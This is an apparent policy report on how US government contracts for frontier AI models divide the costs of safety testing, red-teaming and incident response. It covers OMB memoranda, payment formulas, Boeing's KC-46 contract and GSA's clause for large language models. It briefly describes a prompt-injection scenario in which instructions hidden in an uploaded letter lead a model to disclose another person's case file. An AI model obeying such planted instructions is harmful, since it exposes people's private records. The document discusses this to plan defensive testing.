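# Designing Government Contracts for Frontier AI: Who Pays for Safety Testing, Red-Teaming and Incident Response

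## How governments buy frontier AI and what safety work costs money

A government that wants to use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available, usually buys access to a model that a private company has built and runs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Public bodies seldom have the means to build their own. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites a US senator's 2023 statement that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools in federal agencies. It also found that five of the seven cities it studied had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

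A government's contract for access to frontier AI sets a price, describes the service and settles, well or badly, who pays to keep the service safe. That work includes safety evaluation, red-teaming and incident response. Safety evaluation is planned testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. Incident response means finding, containing and repairing whatever goes wrong in use. If the contract doesn't specify who pays for this work, either someone pays for it anyway or it doesn't get done.

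### Four routes to a model

Most of the published rules and contract texts are American. The simplest arrangement in the United States is a contract between an agency and a supplier under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchasing. If the supplier is the developer, the two parties who know most about the system have signed the same contract. The FAR also provides standard clauses and a dispute process for matters the parties did not settle themselves. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that this process favors the government, which can end a contract for its own convenience and direct changes, while a contractor who objects normally has to keep working and claim compensation later, usually in money. The FAR's usual terms for commercial products are less one-sided and require both parties to agree to a change. A developer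 and an agency that disagree about who owes an extra round of tests can therefore use an established process to resolve the dispute, though it is slow.

A quicker route is to order from a schedule, a catalogue of offers with terms already negotiated. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, signs an umbrella contract with each supplier, and agencies place orders under it. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule in August 2025, making them available to federal, state and local governments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA also makes government-wide deals directly with technology producers under a programme called OneGov. An agency that orders from the schedule gets whatever testing terms GSA negotiated and has to write any others into its own order.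 GSA plans to add its new clause for large language models, in effect since 19 October 2026, to the schedule contracts, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Other transaction agreements fall outside the standard procurement rules. Agencies often use them for prototypes, and the parties are again the agency and the developer. The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic of July 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million, took this form. These agreements are attractive because they avoid the standard rules, but they also lack the default terms those rules provide. The federal statute on contract disputes does not apply, so dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies exist only if the parties wrote them in, as Tillipman explains. The same must be true of testing, so if an agreement does not say who pays to re-test a changed model, no standard clause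 settles the question.

Agencies can also buy indirectly, through a reseller that sells a developer's model or an integrator that builds it into its own product. The agency contracts with the reseller or integrator, which has a separate commercial agreement with the developer, so the agency and the developer may have no contract with each other. Claude reached the US military's classified networks this way, inside the Maven Smart System made by the software company Palantir. One reason to use a middleman is that FedRAMP, the US government's security accreditation programme for cloud services, is slow. FedScoop found AI companies selling through Microsoft's and Amazon's established cloud platforms while they waited for accreditation.

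Safety work is harder to arrange when an agency buys a model indirectly, through an integrator. An agency that wants the developer to run a test has to ask the integrator, which can insist only if its own agreement with the developer allows it to. The standard remedy is a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to impose a contract term on its subcontractors. The Pentagon took a step in that direction in October 2026 with guidance on political neutrality and factual accuracy in AI systems. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the guidance covers subcontractors that help to provide the model. But a flow-down can't supply information that the middleman never had. Pentagon officials conceded in the same guidance that what a contractor can disclose will depend on its place in the supply chain and its relationship with the developer, according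 to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Middlemen also add filters, standing instructions or extra training to a model. Each addition can change how the model behaves, and the developer's own tests won't have covered it.

Governments also acquire some AI outside these routes, or at least without the checks that go with them. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and found that staff could acquire free or very cheap AI tools without the usual review, because the review starts only above a certain price. The sample is small and leans towards large cities, so it can't show how common this is. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that scrutiny depends on a tool's price, which has little to do with the damage the tool can do.

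### The two OMB memoranda

Civilian agencies follow two memoranda on AI issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), governs how they buy it.

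The heaviest duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, or on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. Before using such a system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency has no access to the model's code or data, as is often the case, OMB tells it to query the service and observe the answers, or to give the vendor evaluation data and collect the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that includes a summary of direct costs and expected savings, and comments from a reviewer who was not involved in the development. After deployment, it must monitor the system, particularly for changes. It must also train operators, provide for human oversight, give affected people a route to human review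 where appropriate, and take feedback. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system for that purpose.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would raise risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the same officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where it can. An agency that begins with a pilot can therefore sign a contract that includes no money for most of these practices, and learn what they cost only when the pilot grows.

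M-25-22 covers the contract itself. Agencies must test proposed systems before award, to the greatest extent practicable. Their contracts must let them monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and vendors must give them the access and time to do it. The agency must use test data that it has defined itself, and should keep that data out of the vendor's reach. The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures and cannot stop the agency from sharing the results internally. It must also include terms on data, privacy and protection against lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too expensive.

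OMB is much less strict about model updates. It only *encourages* agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also says agencies *should consider* asking for advance notice of new features. These terms might be enough for ordinary software, but a frontier model can behave quite differently after an update, in which case the agency can learn little about the new version from its tests of the old one.

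M-25-22 applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to any option to extend an older contract that an agency exercises after that date. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI acquired as a component of a national security system, which includes much military use. It also excludes common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. A chatbot subscription would be covered because AI is the product's main purpose. In December 2025 OMB issued a further memorandum, M-26-04, on factual accuracy and political neutrality in language models. OMB tells agencies there to amend existing contracts, where practicable, before they exercise an option, as The Vanguard USA reports. This makes an option a natural time to add new duties to an old contract and to negotiate their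 price.

Neither of the April memoranda specifies who pays for tests, although OMB requires the vendor to provide "access and time" for them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also found that AI guidance layered on top of the FAR makes it hard to tell at what stage of a purchase the risk assessment belongs. The stage affects how the expense is divided. If the assessment comes before award, the agency pays to examine several candidates and each bidder pays for its own demonstrations, whereas after award the whole expense falls on one supplier and one contract.

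### Four kinds of safety work and their default payers

OMB assigns duties without providing money for them, so by default, whoever must do the work and cannot bill for it under the contract usually pays. Who that is differs for each kind of safety work.

Developers pay for general testing before release. They test each new model once for all customers, looking for dangerous capabilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards, and would do so even if no government bought it. Agencies contribute through the price, as other customers do. But developers also choose what to test, and they have no particular reason to study how a tax office or a veterans' hospital would use the model.

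Testing a model in the agency's own configuration falls mainly on the agency. Suppose a benefits office connects a model to its case files and lets it read letters that claimants upload. The office needs to know whether someone could hide instructions in a letter that make the model disclose another person's file. The developer's general tests can measure how well the model resists such attacks on average, but finding out whether one would work here requires a test with this office's documents, permissions and connected tools. For high-impact uses, OMB makes the agency responsible for testing, so unless the contract says otherwise, the agency pays for the staff, the test data and probably the model usage charges. If the vendor has agreed to help, it pays for its own engineers' time. OMB also allows the vendor to do the testing instead, provided that the agency oversees it closely and gets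 results detailed enough to reproduce where practicable. The vendor then bears the cost and will want to recover it in the price.

Continued red-teaming as models change is the kind most likely to have no payer. The expense recurs when the supplier replaces the model, and the supplier decides when to do that. For high-impact systems, OMB expects agencies to reassess after a "significant modification", a change big enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. In principle, then, the agency pays again each time. But an agency can only re-test after a change it knows about, and OMB merely suggests asking for notice. For uses below the high-impact line, neither the agency nor the supplier has a firm duty to repeat the tests. The developer will continue whatever red-teaming it thinks its product needs, at its own expense, but no one may check whether this agency's set-up is still safe.

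The supplier and the agency each pay for part of incident response. The supplier normally pays to repair its own model, since its other customers need the repair as well. The agency pays to identify which records or decisions the fault affected, correct them, notify the people affected, and do the work by hand in the meantime. The manual work can be a large expense. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact systems that perform badly, which in effect means planning to bear the cost of working without them. Whether the agency can recover any of its costs depends on the contract's warranty and liability terms. If the agency buys through an integrator, its contractual claim is against the integrator, even if the fault was in the developer's model.

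### Public test bodies and the published cost figures

Governments also pay for some safety testing separately from any purchase. In the US, a small Commerce Department unit evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The unit was known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models, often before their release and with the developer's cooperation. When either body tests a model, taxpayers pay for its staff and the developer provides access at its own expense.

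The budgets of CAISSI and its British counterpart are among the few public figures on what AI safety work costs. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British body's budget, which would put the British figure at roughly $80 million. Both budgets also pay for research and standards writing, so dividing them by the number of models examined would give a poor estimate of what a test costs. Figures for what developers and private evaluators spend on a given model are even harder to find. OMB directed GSA to build an online repository of agencies' purchasing knowledge, which may include negotiated costs for common AI systems, but only the executive branch can see it. Agencies must summarise the direct costs in their impact assessments, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish those assessments.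 A contracting officer therefore has very little public information for judging whether a supplier's quote for red-teaming is reasonable.

US agencies cannot at present safely rely on public test bodies to save money on testing. CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports, and its staff now answer informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited by AP. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it addresses costs. Even a well-funded institute that published its work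 openly would study the model in general, so the benefits office would still have to test the model on its own letters and case files.

### Four ideas from economics

Economists have names for the difficulties that keep turning up in contracts of this sort.

Hidden information is something important that one party knows before signing and the other does not. A developer knows how its model did in all its internal tests, but the agency has to judge the bid without the results the developer never published.

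Hidden action means that one party cannot observe what the other does after signing a contract. A supplier that promised thorough red-teaming can assign two junior people to it for a week, and the agency may not be able to tell from the report.

An incomplete contract does not settle what happens in every possible situation, because the parties could not foresee them all or could not describe them in terms a court could check. Every contract for frontier AI is incomplete, since nobody can list what a model released two years from now will be able to do.

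Hold-up occurs when one party has committed itself to a deal and the other uses its dependence to get better terms. For example, once an agency has retrained its staff and rebuilt its software around one model, the supplier can ask for more money to keep testing the model.

These problems help explain several of OMB's rules. Keeping test data from the vendor guards against a form of hidden action, in which the vendor trains the model on the test and makes the score meaningless. Trying out systems before award uncovers some of the hidden information, and the terms on lock-in make hold-up less profitable. The rules do least about incompleteness, such as a contract's failure to cover the cost of re-testing a changed model. Johnson and colleagues found that the knowledge gap between governments and vendors was one of three main problems in city purchasing, and concluded that reforms had not yet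 closed it. Federal agencies have more expertise than most cities, but they still know far less than vendors about the systems they are buying.

### An invented purchase

The hypothetical purchase below illustrates these problems with numbers. Its figures are not estimates of real costs.

In this example, an agency buys access to a frontier model for one base year, with two option years, each of which it can order or decline under the same contract. Providing the service costs the supplier $20 million a year. Safety work specific to this contract costs another $4 million a year and covers tests in the agency's configuration, red-teaming after each change of model, and people on call for incidents. The $4 million excludes the developer's general testing before release, because that would happen without this customer. For simplicity, the example ignores profit and inflation.

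A price that covers the supplier's expected costs is then $24 million a year, or $72 million over three years. Safety work makes up a sixth of it. A rival with the same costs who leaves out the safety work can offer $60 million, and a buyer who compares only the totals will see a saving of $12 million. At signature, the buyer owes only the $24 million for the base year. The other $48 million depends on two later decisions, and by then switching suppliers will probably cost the buyer more than it would have at the start.

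## Choosing how to pay: fixed price, cost reimbursement or a separate line for safety

The $24 million a year in the hypothetical purchase is an estimate. The supplier may spend more if it replaces the model often and must red-team each replacement. It may spend less because it has found a cheaper way to test or has quietly dropped some tests. The payment terms determine who gains or loses from the difference, and therefore how much a supplier can make by skipping work that nobody checks.

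### The payment rule

Most contracts pay according to some version of this formula:

P = a + bC

In the formula P = a + bC, P is what the buyer pays, C is what the supplier spends, a is a fixed sum, and b is the share of the supplier's cost that the buyer repays. In a fixed-price contract b is 0, so the buyer pays the fixed sum a, however much the work costs. In a cost-reimbursement contract b is 1, so the buyer repays all of the supplier's cost and adds a fee, a. Incentive contracts set b between 0 and 1, usually with a ceiling on the total price.

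The supplier's profit is P − C = a − (1 − b)C, so every dollar it avoids spending adds 1 − b dollars to its profit. Suppose the supplier in the hypothetical purchase skips $1 million of red-teaming and the agency cannot tell. The table sets a so that the agency expects to pay $24 million in each case.

| Share repaid (b) | Fixed sum (a) | Buyer pays if the supplier does all the work | Buyer pays if the supplier skips $1 million | Supplier keeps |
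|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $24 million | $24 million | $24 million | $1 million |
| 0.5 | $12 million | $24 million | $23.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 | $0 | $24 million | $23 million | $0 |

A high b reduces the supplier's gain from real savings as well as from skipped work, so it is a less obvious choice than these numbers suggest. Suppose the supplier's engineers automate part of the red-teaming and get the same coverage for $1 million less. Under a fixed price the supplier keeps the whole million, which is a good reason to automate. At b = 1 it gains nothing, and it may prefer to keep a large team whose wages the government pays.

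A high b also means the agency has to audit the supplier. Under a fixed price, it doesn't need to know how many hours the testers worked, but when it repays costs, it needs time sheets, computing bills and a rule for dividing the pay of on-call staff who serve several customers. The zero in the last row of the table also holds only if the supplier bills honestly. A supplier that skips the $1 million of work and bills for it anyway keeps the full $1 million, whatever b is.

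An agency that reimburses costs has to check the contractor's bills, while an agency that pays a fixed price has to check the tests themselves. Bills are usually easier to check because an auditor can compare time sheets with payroll records without knowing anything about red-teaming. But an accurate bill for 1,000 hours doesn't show that the testers used those hours well.

### Changes, unmeasured tasks and unspecified quality

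The best-known argument for reimbursing costs is that it makes changes of plan easier to handle. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models this argument, drawing on practice in private construction. A buyer can pay for a fuller design before signing, which reduces the number of changes later. A fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to economise, but the two sides must renegotiate every change the design missed, which is expensive. If the buyer reimburses costs, the builder can do the changed work and bill for it. Fixed prices therefore suit simple projects, which are cheap to specify in full, and cost reimbursement suits complex ones.

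Some evidence suggests that these renegotiation costs matter in practice. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) studied highway repair contracts and found that the expense of later changes significantly affected bids. Bidders apparently raise their prices in advance when they expect disputes. Highway repair is an easier case than model testing, though, because an engineer can measure the asphalt.

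Model testing is complex in Bajari and Tadelis's sense, since any contract for it will be incomplete. Their analysis also assumes that the buyer and the builder are about equally unsure which changes will come. That assumption fits model testing less well, because the developer decides when to replace its model. If the agency reimburses the full cost of re-testing, the developer can release new versions as often as it likes without paying for the tests they require.

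Another difficulty is that an agency can measure only some of what it wants from a tester. In their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easy to measure and some not. A strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. The employer may do better to reward everything weakly, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Gibbons's 2001 review of incentive theory, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses the phrase "get what you pay for" for such problems.

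In red-teaming, for example, an agency can count attack attempts but can't easily score how inventive they were. If it pays per attempt, a supplier can run a script that sends 100,000 slight variations on a known attack, instead of having a specialist spend the two weeks it might take to build a new one around a claimant's letter. A single fixed price for the whole contract has much the same effect, because the supplier can measure its own costs very well and keeps each dollar it saves as profit.

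Holmström and Milgrom assume that the tasks compete for the same person's effort, which is plausible if one small team of specialists both tests the service and supports it. Weak rewards also work only if the worker will do a decent job on the unmeasured tasks without extra pay, which is less certain here. Developers care about their reputations, which a public failure in a government system would hurt. But a fault that only one agency notices, or that nobody traces to the model, does them little damage.

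Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) when a government should use a contractor rather than its own employees. They assume that a contract can't specify every aspect of quality. A private contractor on a fixed price keeps what it saves, so it looks hard for savings and gives too little weight to the harm they do to quality the contract doesn't cover. Public employees gain less from either cutting costs or improving the service. Their main example is prisons, where an operator can save money by hiring cheaper guards. Their argument implies that a government should do the work itself when cost-cutting could seriously damage quality and a contractor's ideas for improvement would add little.

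In that model both sides can see the quality, even if they couldn't prove it to a court. An agency may not be able to see the quality of red-teaming at all, which makes the problem worse. It can't respond by building its own frontier model, but it can test its own configuration if it has the staff, and the case for doing so is strong. The case is weaker for red-teaming that depends on new methods of attack, because a contractor's ideas matter a lot there and the developer's specialists will often know more than the agency's staff.

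All these arguments apply far more to the testing than to the model service. The agency can check the service's availability, speed and cost itself, so a fixed price is less risky there.

### Boeing's KC-46 tanker

For 15 years, the US Air Force has had a nearly fixed-price contract for a development project that proved harder than expected. In February 2011 it hired Boeing to turn the 767 airliner into the KC-46, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. *KC-46 Tanker* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets out the terms. If development cost more than an agreed target, the Air Force paid 60% of the excess and Boeing paid 40%, until the price reached a ceiling of $4.9 billion. Boeing paid all costs beyond that. In the formula, b was 0.6 up to the ceiling and 0 beyond it. The Air Force also got options on 175 production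 aircraft at fixed or capped prices. It chose this type of contract because it considered the project fairly low-risk, given that the aircraft already existed and most of the military technology was mature.

A price ceiling gives the supplier a stronger incentive to skip tests when costs run high. Suppose the invented purchase had b = 0.5 and a ceiling of $26 million. The price would reach the ceiling once costs reached $28 million. Below that point, the supplier would keep half of whatever it saved by skipping tests, and above it the supplier would keep all of the savings. Above $28 million, the contract would therefore work like a fixed-price contract, at a time when the supplier was already losing money and had the most reason to cut corners.

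Boeing's total losses on the KC-46 tanker had passed $8 billion by January 2026, when it reported another $565 million for the last quarter of 2025, according to Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026). Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, called the deal "a bad contract for the last decade". Results since then look steadier. Defense Daily's *Boeing Takes $280 Million Charge On Air Force One In Second Quarter* described the risk on the KC-46 as low. For the third quarter, Khaleej Times' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) reported earnings of nearly $500 million in Boeing's defence division, about half of it from selling a subsidiary, and mentioned no new tanker charge.

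The price ceiling did protect taxpayers from most of this, and GAO found in 2022 that it had generally limited the government's financial risk. But the Air Force still doesn't have the tanker it ordered. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) lists three critical deficiencies (faults that could kill or injure someone or damage an aircraft) that remained open in February 2026. One is in the boom, the rigid tube that delivers the fuel, and two are in the remote vision system, the cameras and screens the operator uses to guide the boom. The decision to begin full-rate production is about nine years late.

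Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a Senate subcommittee in June 2026 that the service believed it had fixed the vision problem (Stars and Stripes, 2026). But the replacement system's introduction has slipped from October 2025 into 2028, according to *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force has kept buying the aircraft, and in November 2026 it ordered the last 15 under the original contract for just over $2.81 billion.

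The Air Force also bears costs that no price ceiling covers. It has had to fly its old KC-135 tankers on more missions and do more maintenance on them. GAO reported in 2022 that the programme's estimated cost had risen by nearly $1 billion since 2019, mainly because the Air Force had postponed some purchases and had to pay for a new boom.

Boeing is paying to replace the vision system because it didn't give a clear enough picture in all lighting conditions, as the contract required. The Air Force is paying to redesign the boom. It accepted Boeing's proposed figure for stiffness in August 2016 without fully testing the boom, which turned out to be too stiff for lighter aircraft, and officials concluded that the redesign was the Air Force's responsibility. An agency that approves a developer's test plan without trying it out could end up in the same position.

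This one aircraft is good evidence that a fixed price can protect a buyer's budget for years while the buyer waits for a working product. It doesn't show that the contract type caused the faults. Cost reimbursement might have produced the same tanker at a higher cost to taxpayers, and the Air Force's own poor testing contributed a good deal to the boom problem. The losses also don't all come from uncertain development. Ortberg attributed most of the January charge to the rising cost of the 767 airframe, a familiar product.

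Testing a model is harder to police than building a tanker. The Air Force found the boom faults in test flights in 2017 and 2018, and a boom that hits another aircraft can leave visible damage. An agency may never find out that a supplier skipped red-teaming. A supplier that loses money on early prices will also try to recover it later, as Lockheed did earlier with the C-5A transport aircraft. The Air Force plans to buy 75 more KC-46s, and Ortberg has already said that Boeing wants a price that lets it make money.

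### A separate line for safety

An agency can use different values of b for different parts of a contract. It can pay a fixed or per-token price for the service and repay the costs of testing under a separate line item, which is a part of the contract with its own description and price.

In the hypothetical purchase, the agency would pay a fixed $20 million a year for the service. It would also reimburse the actual cost of the safety work, expected to be $4 million, up to a ceiling of perhaps $6 million. The supplier keeps whatever it saves in running the service. If the supplier skips $1 million of red-teaming and bills honestly, it receives $1 million less, so it gains nothing. If it replaces the model halfway through the year and the agency wants another $1 million of tests, their cost fits under the ceiling, and the two sides don't have to argue about whether the original price included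 them.

The separate line also makes omissions visible. The rival who offered $60 million would have to enter zero where others entered $12 million. If the agency needs fewer tests than it expected, it keeps the unspent money.

The weakness of this hybrid is that the supplier can move costs from one line to the other. Suppose the same engineers run the service and test it. If they record $1 million of service work as testing, the supplier spends no more than before, but the agency pays for that work twice, once in the fixed price and again on the testing line. The supplier can also hide skipped tests this way. It does $3 million of testing instead of the expected $4 million, records $1 million of service work as testing, and bills the agency for $4 million. It gains $1 million, as it would have by skipping the same tests under a fixed price.

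The developer could shift other costs in the same way. It might charge this agency for part of its general testing before release, or assign too much of the cost of a shared computing cluster to the testing line. Each charge would look reasonable, since general testing does benefit the agency and the cluster does run its tests.

An agency can make this harder by agreeing before award which costs belong on the testing line and by requiring engineers to record their time by task. The auditor also needs to see the records for the fixed-price service. Auditors don't normally examine the costs behind a fixed price, but here the false charges are for work done on that service, and the testing records alone would show four million dollars of work that engineers actually did. A simpler protection is to hire a separate company to do the testing. That company has no service costs to move onto the testing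 line, though it still needs the developer's cooperation and may know the model less well.

For some tests, the agency could avoid cost audits by agreeing a fixed price per round, say $500,000 each time the supplier repeats a defined set of tests. The agency then buys more rounds when the model changes more often. Within each round b is 0, so the supplier again gains by doing the work cheaply. This is a minor problem if the agency can rerun a sample of the tests and compare the results, but a serious one for exploratory red-teaming, which has no standard result to compare. The agency could sensibly pay a fixed price per round for repeatable tests, and reimburse costs for exploratory red-teaming and for work on incidents whose extent nobody can predict.

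The agency could also set b according to who caused the work. It might repay the full cost of tests it asked for, but only half the cost of re-testing after the developer chose to replace the model. The developer would then have some reason to consider what its changes cost the customer. It would also have some temptation to skimp on those re-tests, since it would keep half of any saving.

Reimbursing a supplier's costs removes most of the reward for doing less, but it doesn't reward good work. Agencies sometimes add milestone payments, which fall due when the supplier passes an agreed stage, or award fees, which they pay for work they judge good.

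### Test runs and per-token prices

Developers often charge for a model by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. The agency's bill rises with use, but the price per token does not change with the developer's costs. A per-token price is therefore a fixed price per unit, with b at 0.

Whether test runs count as billable use depends on the contract. Token-based metering counts a red-teamer's question the same way as a claimant's, so an agency that has agreed to pay for all use should expect a bill for both. The "access and time" that OMB requires from vendors isn't a promise of free usage.

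The charges may be smaller than one would expect. Suppose a round of testing consists of 20,000 runs, averaging 500,000 tokens each, in which the model reads files and uses connected tools. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the round's 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, and six rounds a year would cost $600,000. That is noticeable but manageable compared with $4 million of safety work. Testing with short conversations would cost far less.

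Even so, billing for tests has bad effects. Staff with a limited budget will run fewer tests, and if the agency has bought a fixed number of tokens in advance, each test leaves fewer for the people who need the service. The developer also earns money from re-testing that its own updates made necessary. But if all test use were free, an agency could run its ordinary work through the test account.

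A reasonable compromise is a separate test account with a free allowance for each new version of the model, large enough for the planned tests. Beyond that allowance, the agency could pay the developer's computing cost rather than the full commercial price. If the developer runs the tests and bills them to a cost-reimbursed line, it should also charge for computing at cost, because otherwise it could include its normal profit margin in the reimbursed amount. The contract should also stop the developer from charging for the same tokens on both the service bill and the testing bill, which could easily happen by accident.

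### The 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), makes fixed-price contracts the default for US agencies and encourages them to tie profit to performance. President Trump signed it on 30 April 2026. A contracting officer who wants to reimburse costs or pay by the hour must now justify the choice in writing to the head of the agency.

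According to the order, cost reimbursement gives contractors little incentive to control costs. It cites about $120 billion committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. The payment rule supports that criticism. But the order assumes that fixed-price contracts have clearly defined outcomes, which exploratory red-teaming lacks.

Larger contracts also need the agency head's written approval. The threshold is $100 million at the Pentagon, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security and $10 million at other agencies. Agency heads can delegate the approval, but only to non-career officials. Contracts for emergencies, research and development, or the early development of major systems are exempt. Testing a model that is already on sale probably wouldn't qualify as research.

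For a hybrid contract, only the part without a fixed price counts towards these thresholds, which favours a separate safety line. If an agency bought the whole hypothetical purchase through cost reimbursement, the $72 million would need approval everywhere except the Pentagon. With a separate line, only the $12 million for safety work counts, so NASA and Homeland Security wouldn't need approval either. The order doesn't say whether the two option years count. If they do, most other civilian agencies would still need approval. If only the base year counts, the amount is $4 million, which is below every threshold. All of these agencies would still have to write the justification.

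It is too early to say how strictly agencies will apply this. Trump gave OMB 45 days to issue guidance and procurement officials 120 days to propose changes to the FAR. The law firm Faegre Drinker points out that earlier administrations adopted similar policies "with mixed results".

An older rule may be a bigger obstacle to a cost-reimbursed testing line. Federal law generally bars cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products and services, and agencies will often buy model access as a commercial service. They can pay for some commercial services by the hour, so an agency might have to buy red-teaming that way or under a separate non-commercial contract. Because hourly rates include profit, b is in effect slightly above 1, and the supplier earns more by working slowly. An agency that pays by the hour therefore needs a cap on hours as well as a record of the testers' work.

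## Writing the duties to test, red-team and report changes to the model

A separate line item pays for whatever safety work the contract describes, so the description has to be specific. If an agency budgets $4 million a year for testing without settling who will attack the model and when, it may end up paying for meetings instead of tests.

Agencies that buy through the General Services Administration will start from its standard clause for large language models (GSAR 552.239-7001, or the "GSA LLM clause"). These are AI models trained on vast amounts of data to answer in ordinary language. The clause gives the government a useful right to run its own tests and early warning of some changes. But it doesn't seem to require suppliers to red-team their models, and it assigns almost none of the testing costs.

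### Three versions in seven months

GSA issued a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 and gave suppliers two weeks to comment, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). The draft covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the phrase. It would have banned foreign AI systems outright and stopped suppliers' own policies from blocking a model's answers. Industry objected strongly, especially to its breadth.

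GSA released a second version on 17 June and accepted comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It applied only where a large language model would process government data. It also replaced the foreign ban with a preference for American models, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text on 28 September, effective 19 October.

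GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before formal rulemaking. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation after another round of public comment. The wording could therefore change again.

According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final version applies only when the government is buying a system in which the language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A subscription to Claude or ChatGPT for an agency's staff qualifies. A consultancy that uses a chatbot for its back-office work generally doesn't, even if some government data passes through it, because the government isn't buying the chatbot.

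Coverage is less clear for office software. The June proposal exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, as FedScoop reports, but it still exempts products in which the AI is incidental. An agency that buys a word processor with a built-in assistant could face a dispute over which rule applies, and would do better to settle this before award.

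The clause covers GSA's own contracts and the orders that agencies place under them, so it doesn't apply to the Pentagon's direct agreements with developers. GSA's contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the general rule that they may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means something of value given in exchange. A supplier that has to accept new testing duties partway through a contract can therefore ask for something in return, quite possibly money. A supplier bidding for a new contract has to include the cost of those duties in its price.

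### The government's right to run its own tests

In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments at any time, using the government's own benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers). The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. They would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which a developer's general testing does not. The supplier would have to provide tools and interfaces that let the government run its benchmarks automatically.

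The final clause keeps the right to test, with the same list of subjects, but may have dropped the duty to provide interfaces. FedScoop, Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* all describe the final version in some detail, and none mentions that duty. An agency should check its own contract for the duty and write it into the order if it is missing, because a right to test is of little use if the service cuts off anyone who sends questions too quickly.

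The word "automated" also limits which tests the clause clearly allows. The benefits office can feed 10,000 prepared letters through the model and count how often it discloses another person's file. It's less clear that the office could have a specialist spend two weeks inventing attacks by hand, as red-teaming often involves. Developers' usage policies commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The GSA LLM clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, so a usage policy can't block the automated tests, but the contract needs a separate sentence permitting manual red-teaming.

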